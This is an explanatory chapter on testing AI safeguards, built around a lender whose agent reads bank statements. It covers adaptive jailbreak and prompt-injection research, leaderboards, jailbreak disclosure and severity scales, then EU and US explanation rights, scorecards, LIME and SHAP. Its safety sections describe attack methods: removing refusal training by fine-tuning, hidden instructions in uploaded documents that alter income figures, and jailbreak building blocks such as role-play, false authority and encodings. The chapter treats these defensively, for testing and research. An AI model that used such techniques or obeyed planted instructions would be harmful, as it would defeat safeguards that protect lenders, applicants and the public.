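Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled copy. Publishing a model's weights also lets people use it without the developer's screening, account bans and access tiers, because those run on the developer's servers and a downloaded model runs on the user's own computer. The lender might want such a model because applicants' documents would stay in-house and the version would never change unannounced, but it would have to build its own screening.

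Refusal training remains in a model's published weights, but anyone can remove it by fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that a few hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights), or fewer, consistently undo existing protections. They suggest that this is so easy because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold, and they tried to keep the model from learning it at all.

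A two-stage filter removed text related to biological weapons from the training data. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words and cleared the rest, which made up more than 90 per cent of documents. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set.

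O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, then tested them on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on these questions and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topics, more than ten times as much as earlier protections withstood. The fine-tuning text was still only about 0.05 per cent the size of the original training text, so a well-funded attacker could afford to use more.

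Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that ordinary users don't need. It would not stop a model from forging bank statements, because a model that reads them well has also learned what they look like.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this weakness with circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. But none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing material in the prompt.

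## Testing safeguards and responding when they fail

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would have looked much more secure if the researchers had attacked them only with fine-tuning. The result of any safeguard test depends on which attacks the testers try and how hard they try.

### Setting up the test

The lender could test in five steps whether hidden text in a bank statement can still get a false income into its scoring model.

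1. Write down a claim that the test could refute. The lender's claim might be that hidden instructions change the income used in the score in fewer than 2 per cent of attempts.
2. Fix the attacker's access and budget. The testers can upload documents and read the decision letters, as a broker can, and they get two weeks and 500 uploads.
3. Let the testers adapt. After a failure, they may change the document or switch to another kind of attack.
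4. Count the harm as well as the filters passed. A document that gets past the screener but leaves the income unchanged costs the lender nothing, while one that adds 1,000 euros may lead to a bad loan.
5. Run ordinary documents through the same system and count how many it blocks. A screener that rejects every bank statement would stop every attack.

Testers with more access than a real attacker find more weaknesses in the same time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company gave government testers its classifier scores, details of its safeguards, and models with protection ranging from none to full. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences. If the lender shows its testers the document screener's scores, the test will overstate what a broker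 can do today, but a broker could learn the same information later, for instance from a former employee.

Switching off some safeguards can also reveal faults in the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that with full safeguards, the model always refused a set of requests about evading biological screening. With the separate biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, so the model's own training was contributing little to the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

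To count harmful answers, someone has to judge them. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of 500 prompts written by experts, provides four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the answer to each prompt. It also pairs each prompt with a harmless version to measure how often the model refuses when it shouldn't. For the lender, the harmless versions could be genuine bank statements that tell the reader to disregard an earlier statement.

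Results also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most scores barely changed between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. The lender should therefore repeat its test on a schedule, not only when a supplier announces a change.

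### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had usually tested them only against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

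All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts, and uses them to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate from the model's weights which changes to the text would help, as attacks on image models do.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, with a reward for those that get closer to the goal.
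- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the best attempts over many generations.
- In human red-teaming, more than 500 people attacked the defences in an online competition.

Of these attacks, gradient-based ones need the model's weights, while the others can work with less access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs from those who see only its final answer.

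Two of the defences show how misleading a fixed test can be. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of a prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One common trick was to present the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the harmful action already appears to be part of that request.

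Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and did not tightly limit computing power. Their results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not that a broker could defeat them. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. That is the right standard for a weapons safeguard, because even one successful attack may be too many. A lender can accept a weaker standard, since an attack that costs more than the loan is worth would deter most fraudsters.

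*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how often attacks succeed when the attacker can keep trying after a first failure. A language model attacked other models in 21 scenarios and could read each response before trying again. The defending models treated every round as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0 per cent of the time within 15 rounds.

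Adaptation may not explain all of that rise. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 14 per cent of the time. The cause matters little to the lender, because a test with one attempt per attack would have missed the problem either way.

The averages also hide large differences. Overall, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3 per cent of cases and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1 per cent, a difference too small to rank them. But in one scenario they succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7 per cent against GPT-5.4, a large gap even allowing for the small number of runs. The lender therefore needs to test on its own task, with its own documents and tools.

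### Leaderboards and the cost of a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) break jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as role-plays, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-assembled ones on each model. The requests covered five domains of threat: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosive; and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain.

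| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

An attacker with FAR.AI's tools and no particular skill could break Grok 4.5's safeguards on cyber requests for $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI argues that developers with weaker safeguards could strengthen them using methods their competitors already use.

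The zeros need careful reading. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the probability of 1,500 failures in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.2 per cent:

1 − 0.05^(1/1500) ≈ 0.002

If all 1,500 attempts fail, that is good evidence that the success rate is below 0.2 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound), but not that it is zero. When no attempt succeeds, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. To support its claim of less than 2 per cent, the lender would need about 150 independent attempts without a success.

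The bound holds only for the kind of attack tested. FAR.AI's attempts share building blocks, so they aren't fully independent, and the experts' combinations aren't a random sample. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, including the automated method UK AISI used to get past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. They therefore call their standard a minimum. Safeguards that fail it are below the current state of the art, but other attacks may still get past safeguards that meet it.

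In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse at 1.4 and 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because an attempt can succeed without being a universal jailbreak.

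If each of the broker's hundred versions of a hidden instruction had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In practice, success depends heavily on who is attacking. Gray Swan counts 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 participants, of whom only 1,179 ever broke a model. An average success rate therefore understates the risk from a skilled attacker and overstates the risk from most others.

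For the lender, resistance to prompt injection matters more than weapons safeguards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, gives the tracker's finding that 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. A lender that chose an open model to keep documents in-house could lose more in security than it gained in confidentiality, unless it strictly limited the agent's tools.

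UK AISI has used a rougher measure, the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after his team had tested GPT-5, Davies compared two models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak took about 10 minutes for the first, because a known public attack worked, and over seven hours for the second. The team had still broken every model it had tried.

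Protection also varied within a single model, which took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to targeted work on safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more robust. This is consistent with FAR.AI's later results, in which the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold among models near the frontier. A good result on biological weapons is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse to help a loan officer forge a bank statement, because the developer may have put much less work into preventing such forgery.

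### Reports, patches and disclosure

People outside the company find many faults after release, and bug bounties pay them to report these. Contests serve a similar purpose, and Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that one has $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models. Anthropic says public bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge.

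Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that most researchers still have no good way to report a jailbreak. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes, and their bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with no end date. Other developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the developer of Grok about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so both of them have a stake in better reporting.)

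Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But an indefinite NDA keeps the jailbreak from other developers whose models may have the same weakness. Zou (2025) found in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks on agents also worked on other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and let the researcher publish after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center has handled ordinary software flaws in much the same way since 1988.

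A patch may stop only the exact attack that was reported. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks before using them because they expected developers to have blocked the original wording but not the underlying method. In 2025, after government testers disguised harmful exchanges with an encoding, Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking only that encoding. A redesign takes longer, so a developer may need a quick patch first.

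If someone reports a hidden instruction that fools the lender's agent, the lender should fix the flaw, then test reworded versions of the instruction and rerun its harmless documents. It should also search the original uploads for the same trick, since somebody may have used it before the report, and review any loan that depended on a manipulated income.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most drastic response is to withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* attributes the brief suspension to export controls, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". Their wording casts doubt on whether the jailbreak worked as claimed and how much it unlocked. A narrow jailbreak would be a weak reason to cut off every user.

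The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Anthropic judges a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools attackers already have, so it sees little damage in one that only gets Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find. A government might reasonably worry more about what the next jailbreak will let attackers do, given how capable the model is. The two had no agreed scale for comparing their judgements.

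Anthropic brought the model back with stricter screening and opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, send it to other developers, and publish it once the timing is agreed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute these open terms to outside pressure, since Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed.

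A customer can lose access to a rented model with a few days' notice or less. The lender handles about 200 applications per working day. If an employee needs ten minutes to copy the figures from one applicant's documents, replacing the agent would take about 33 hours of work a day, which is more than four full-time employees could do. The lender could instead keep a second model ready, but it would have to test that model in advance with the same attacks and documents.

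### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own in November. Both resemble CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two strikingly similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the Forum's scale.

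| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains over existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of task it unlocks | Breadth | Capability scope |
| How little effort and skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker can find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| How the scores combine | The sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower | Severity (gain and scope) plus likelihood (deployment and discovery), with capability gain as both floor and ceiling |
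| Result | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

The Forum scores each component from zero to three. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

Anthropic illustrates its scale with a hypothetical jailbreak involving Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If the jailbreak had made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If it worked only for this flaw, its breadth score would be zero, which would lower the sum. But Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level for a severe result, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software. On the Forum's scale, scope would also be zero, but the high capability gain would keep the rating from falling too far.

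Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give attackers nothing they couldn't get from existing tools. Its capability gain would be zero, which makes it CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale and puts it at the bottom of the Forum's, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both years.

Because this baseline moves, a jailbreak of a better-protected model may score zero if Grok 4.5 gives the same help for $24. That is a fair estimate of the extra danger, but it means one developer's weak safeguards can make another's failures look harmless. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero still calls for ordinary remedies, such as enforcing the platform's rules.

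The scales also don't settle who assigns the scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but point out that developers have a reason to understate jailbreaks of their own models. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and developers to publish how often they overrule the expert.

Both scales deal with cyberattacks, so the lender needs its own scale, based on the losses in its threat model. A loan officer who jailbreaks the agent into forging a bank statement gains little, because they could forge one with image-editing software. A hidden instruction that raises the recorded income for every client of a broker is much more serious, even though it unlocks only one action.

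## Deciding what explanation is owed and whether to use a readable model

Suppose the safeguards work, and the lender declines application 5120 based on figures nobody has tampered with. Several people may want to know why, and each has a different decision to make.

| Reader | What they have to decide | A useful answer about application 5120 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to contest the refusal, correct a figure or apply again | "We recorded debts of 15,000 euros. With debts of 12,000 euros or less, we would have accepted you." |
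| Loan officer | Whether to overrule the model | The score was 80 and the limit is 100. The debt figure comes from a bank statement that is three months old. |
| Developer | Whether the model needs repair | All thirty inputs, the model version and what each input added to the score |
| Regulator | Whether the rule is lawful | The whole rule, the reason for using each input, and refusal rates for different groups |

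The developer, the applicant and the regulator each need a different explanation. The developer's list of thirty inputs would make it hard for the applicant to find the one figure they can act on. The two sentences written for the applicant would leave out the refusal rates for different groups, which the regulator needs. Putting the explanation written for the regulator in every letter would help a fraud ring copy the lender's model.

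Applicants depend on the explanation most, because they have no other way to learn how the system reached its decision. According to the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can give their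 point of view, contest the decision and demand that a person step in.

Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". How much information this required was unclear for years, until the Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness automatically. When she asked how, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The agency argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

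The Court decided four points that matter to the lender.

- CK has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the score she received differs from the one behind the refusal, the agency has to explain how it reached the real one.
- A complex formula on its own is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the model is no excuse for leaving the explanation out.
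- A national court could accept an explanation that tells CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation.
- A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

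The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A concise, intelligible letter may still fall short if its explanation is merely plausible. The ruling also fits the idea that different readers need different explanations. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores covering a year. A court may need material like that to check the agency's account, but the formula alone would not have told CK why she was refused.

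A lender may still be subject to Article 22 even if a loan officer signs each refusal. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court had already held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. An officer who follows the score every time therefore probably makes little legal difference. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the ruling did not settle how much the person must be told.

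### The AI Act after the 2026 postponement

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act also requires the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) to make the system transparent enough that the organisation using it (the deployer) can interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions. The lender built its own scoring model, so it is both provider and deployer and must write the instructions for its own loan officers.

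Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person, such as a loan applicant, ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision. The decision must significantly affect the person, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on the output of a high-risk system but need not be fully automated, so the right also applies when a loan officer makes the decision using a score. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect, given the GDPR.

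In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. The requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so formally it already applies.

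An applicant may not be able to use this right yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. With some exceptions, such as the outright bans, the Act covers systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The lender's yearly retraining on the same thirty inputs may not count as a significant change, but replacing the scoring model with a different kind probably would. The lender would be unwise to rely on this gap, since the GDPR right applies regardless.

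### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

If the lender also operated in the United States, it would have to give reasons even for decisions that a person made. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a declined applicant to the specific principal reasons. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice when the refusal relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file.

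The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explained in two circulars how these duties apply to algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that creditors may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that ticking a reason on the official sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was actually a principal one. The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with existing law.

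The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation of the law but left the Act and the regulation in place, so a lender still has to name the principal reasons, whatever kind of model it uses.

### A scorecard and an additive model

These duties are easier to meet if people can read the model itself. The oldest readable model in lending is the scorecard. Here is an invented one for the lender, with only four inputs.

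| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | below 1,500 euros: 10 | 1,500 to 2,500: 20 | above 2,500: 35 |
| Existing debts | up to 5,000 euros: 40 | 5,001 to 12,000: 25 | above 12,000: 5 |
| Years in current job | under 1: 5 | 1 to 4: 15 | over 4: 25 |
| Missed payments in two years | none: 40 | one: 20 | two or more: 0 |

The lender adds up the points and accepts anyone with at least 100. The applicant in case 5120 earns 2,100 euros a month, owes 15,000, has been in the job for three years and has missed no payments. That makes 20 + 5 + 15 + 40 = 80 points. If the applicant had owed 12,000 euros or less, the total would have been 100.

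The points come from past loans. A statistical program, usually a logistic regression, estimates how much each band changes the logarithm of the odds that a borrower repays. The developer then rescales these estimates and rounds them. Suppose 100 points stand for odds of 19 to 1, or a 5 per cent probability of default, and every 20 points double the odds:

log(odds) = log 19 + ((points − 100) / 20) × log 2

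At 80 points, the odds are 9.5 to 1, and the probability of default is about 9.5 per cent.

Even with a scorecard, the principal reason depends on what the lender compares the applicant with. Measured against the maximum score, the applicant lost 35 points on debts, 15 on income and 10 on the job, so debts come first. But suppose the lender's applicants mostly earn well and owe a lot, and average 33 points for income and 12 for debts. Measured against that average, the applicant is 13 points short on income and only 7 on debts, so income comes first. Both rankings are faithful to the scorecard. The lender should fix the comparison in advance so that nobody can choose the one that gives the less awkward reason.

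Bands are crude. An applicant who owes 12,001 euros loses 20 points for the last euro. An additive model replaces each column of points with a learned curve:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₃₀(x₃₀)

Each function f turns one input into a contribution, b is a constant, and z is the score. The income curve might rise steeply up to 2,000 euros a month and flatten out above 4,000. Developers can plot all thirty curves and look for shapes that make no sense. If the curve for years in the job has a peak at zero, the website may have recorded blank answers as zero. Developers can correct those records and refit the model, or flatten the peak by hand. An additive model also can't give a bonus to an odd combination of job title and account age, because each curve uses only one input.

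Using separate curves also limits the model, because they can't show whether debt is more dangerous for someone who has just changed jobs. A developer can add a term for the pair, f(debts, years in job), which people can still read as a coloured grid.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Many lenders use a more complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can cause catastrophic harm. She wants developers to build models that are readable from the start.

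The lender example illustrates one reason to agree with her. Suppose the lender explains its black-box model with a simpler model that imitates it, and the two agree on 95 per cent of applications. For 2,500 of the 50,000 applications a year, the letter would be based on a model that would have decided the other way. Even when the models agree, they may have reached the same answer using different factors. If the simpler model imitated the original perfectly, the lender could use it instead. This objection is weaker against counterfactual explanations, because the lender can check them by rerunning the original model with the changed figures.

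*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also counts secret models as black boxes. It gives the example of the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where single errors matter little. For high-stakes decisions, the paper questions whether a black box is ever necessary and says that most people never try to build a readable model.

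One serious objection to readable models is that some data can't go into a scorecard. The lender's language model reads scanned payslips, and a table of points for each pixel would mean nothing. Rudin lists computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace black boxes, so she doesn't accept this as a general limit. But nobody has a readable model that can do everything the lender's agent does.

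The other reply is that a black-box model may be more accurate. The lender's thirty numbers are tabular data, where a complicated model's advantage is often small, but giving up even a small advantage can be expensive. Suppose the lender grants 30,000 loans a year, and 4.0 per cent of borrowers default if the black-box model chooses them, compared with 4.2 per cent under the additive model. The additive model then produces 60 more bad loans a year, which at 6,000 euros each cost 360,000 euros, more than three times what the lender tolerates in losses from manipulated documents.

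Whether the difference is real is another matter. In a test on 10,000 past loans, a default rate of 4 per cent has a standard error of about 0.2 points:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002

The gap is no larger than the chance variation in either rate. Comparing the models on the same loans reduces the noise, but the lender would probably want several years of data before choosing the black box and accepting its less reliable explanations. The test is also limited to people who received a loan, so neither model has data on whether the declined applicants would have repaid.

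For the scoring model, the lender should build the readable version first and give it up only if a gap persists on new loans. A readable model is easier to copy, though. The small scorecard contains 12 point values and 8 boundaries, and every letter that names a boundary reveals it. A fraud ring could rebuild the scorecard from a few dozen applications. Under the lender's threat model, a rough copy is acceptable only if making it takes thousands. The lender would have to relax that requirement and rely on checking the inputs, so that someone who knows the rule still can't get past it with false information.

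### Where readability runs out

A model in a readable form can still have too many terms for anyone to follow. With 30 inputs, an additive model that includes every pair has 465 terms, 30 for single inputs and 435 for pairs. A computer can list them all for one applicant, but a loan officer can't keep them all in mind, and a letter listing only the three largest would omit the other 462.

Correlated inputs cause a less visible problem. Suppose the model uses both stated income, x₁, and average monthly deposits, x₂, and the two were nearly equal in all past loans. These three rules then give nearly the same scores:

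- 20x₁
- 10x₁ + 10x₂
- 40x₁ − 20x₂

The rules fit the training data about equally well, so a small change in the data may switch the model from one to another. Applicants who received a letter based on the third rule would read that higher deposits counted against them. The rules also give different results for anyone whose income and deposits differ, such as someone paid partly in cash. Dropping one of the two inputs makes the model easier to read and usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

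The hardest limit for the lender is that errors can occur before the scoring model runs. Suppose the applicant in case 5120 had already repaid a 4,000-euro loan, but the language model counted it as open when it read the bank statement. The applicant's real debts were 11,000 euros, which would have brought the total to 100 points. The explanation that debts were above 12,000 euros accurately describes how the scorecard produced its result, but the refusal is still wrong because the debt figure was wrong.

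In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out that the right to check one's own data is separate from the right to information about the logic, and comes from the opening sentence of Article 15(1). The lender can satisfy both rights if the letter states the debt figure and which document it came from, since the applicant is the person most likely to spot the repaid loan.

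This works only while the language model copies facts. If the lender asked it to read the whole file and rate the applicant's "financial stability" from 1 to 10, that rating could become another line on the scorecard, but nobody could check it against a page of the bank statement. The scorecard would show how the rating affected the score but not how the model arrived at it.

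## Explaining one decision of a black-box model

Suppose that after several years of new loans the black-box model still picks better borrowers than the additive one, and the lender switches to it. The black-box model adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees. Tree-based models are a common choice for credit scoring, and were the main type used for it by the 13 banks that attended European Central Bank (ECB) workshops on their use of AI in 2025 (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025, *AI's impact on banking*). A person can read one small tree but not the sum of hundreds, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision that a separate method produces afterwards.

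Application 5120 listed a monthly income of 2,100 euros and debts of 15,000 euros. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the new model uses only these two inputs. It gives each application an approval score from 0 to 1, and the lender accepts scores of 0.60 or more. This applicant gets 0.10.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which inputs move the score when the application changes slightly? | Many runs of the model |
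| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much did each input contribute to the gap between this score and a comparison score? | Many runs, and applicants to compare with |
| Gradient methods | How sensitive is the output to each pixel or word? | The model's weights |
| Counterfactual search | What would have had to differ for the decision to differ? | Many runs, and a measure of distance |

### A simple model around one case

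*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a simple model that only has to match the black box's outputs for inputs close to the case being explained. For application 5120, it would work as follows.

1. Make thousands of copies of the application with altered incomes and debts.
2. Run the black-box model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
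4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the scores, so that close copies count most.

The result might be:

score ≈ 0.10 + 0.02 × (extra income in hundreds of euros) − 0.03 × (extra debt in thousands)

For text, LIME deletes words instead of changing numbers, and for images it greys out patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier's 94 per cent accuracy on test posts gave no sign of a problem, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class.

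The stand-in becomes unreliable further from the applicant. According to the formula above, paying off all 15,000 euros would raise the score only to 0.10 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.55, which is still a refusal. The black-box model might accept the applicant at debts of 6,000 euros, if its score rises faster as debts fall. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo argue in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that LIME fails for credit refusals when the declined and accepted applicants are too far apart for one straight line to fit. With a larger σ, the stand-in covers more distance but usually fits less well near the applicant.

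### Sharing out the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a feature attribution method, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings of a set S of inputs, written v(S), are the model's score when only those inputs are known.

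| Known inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income alone | 0.40 |
| Debt alone | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.10 |

Income lowers the score by 0.10 if it comes first, but by 0.25 if debt is already known. The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the inputs could become known:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before input i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

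- Income: ½ (0.40 − 0.50) + ½ (0.10 − 0.35) = −0.175
- Debt: ½ (0.35 − 0.50) + ½ (0.10 − 0.40) = −0.225

The two values add up to −0.40, the whole distance from 0.50 to 0.10, and debt is the main reason for the refusal.

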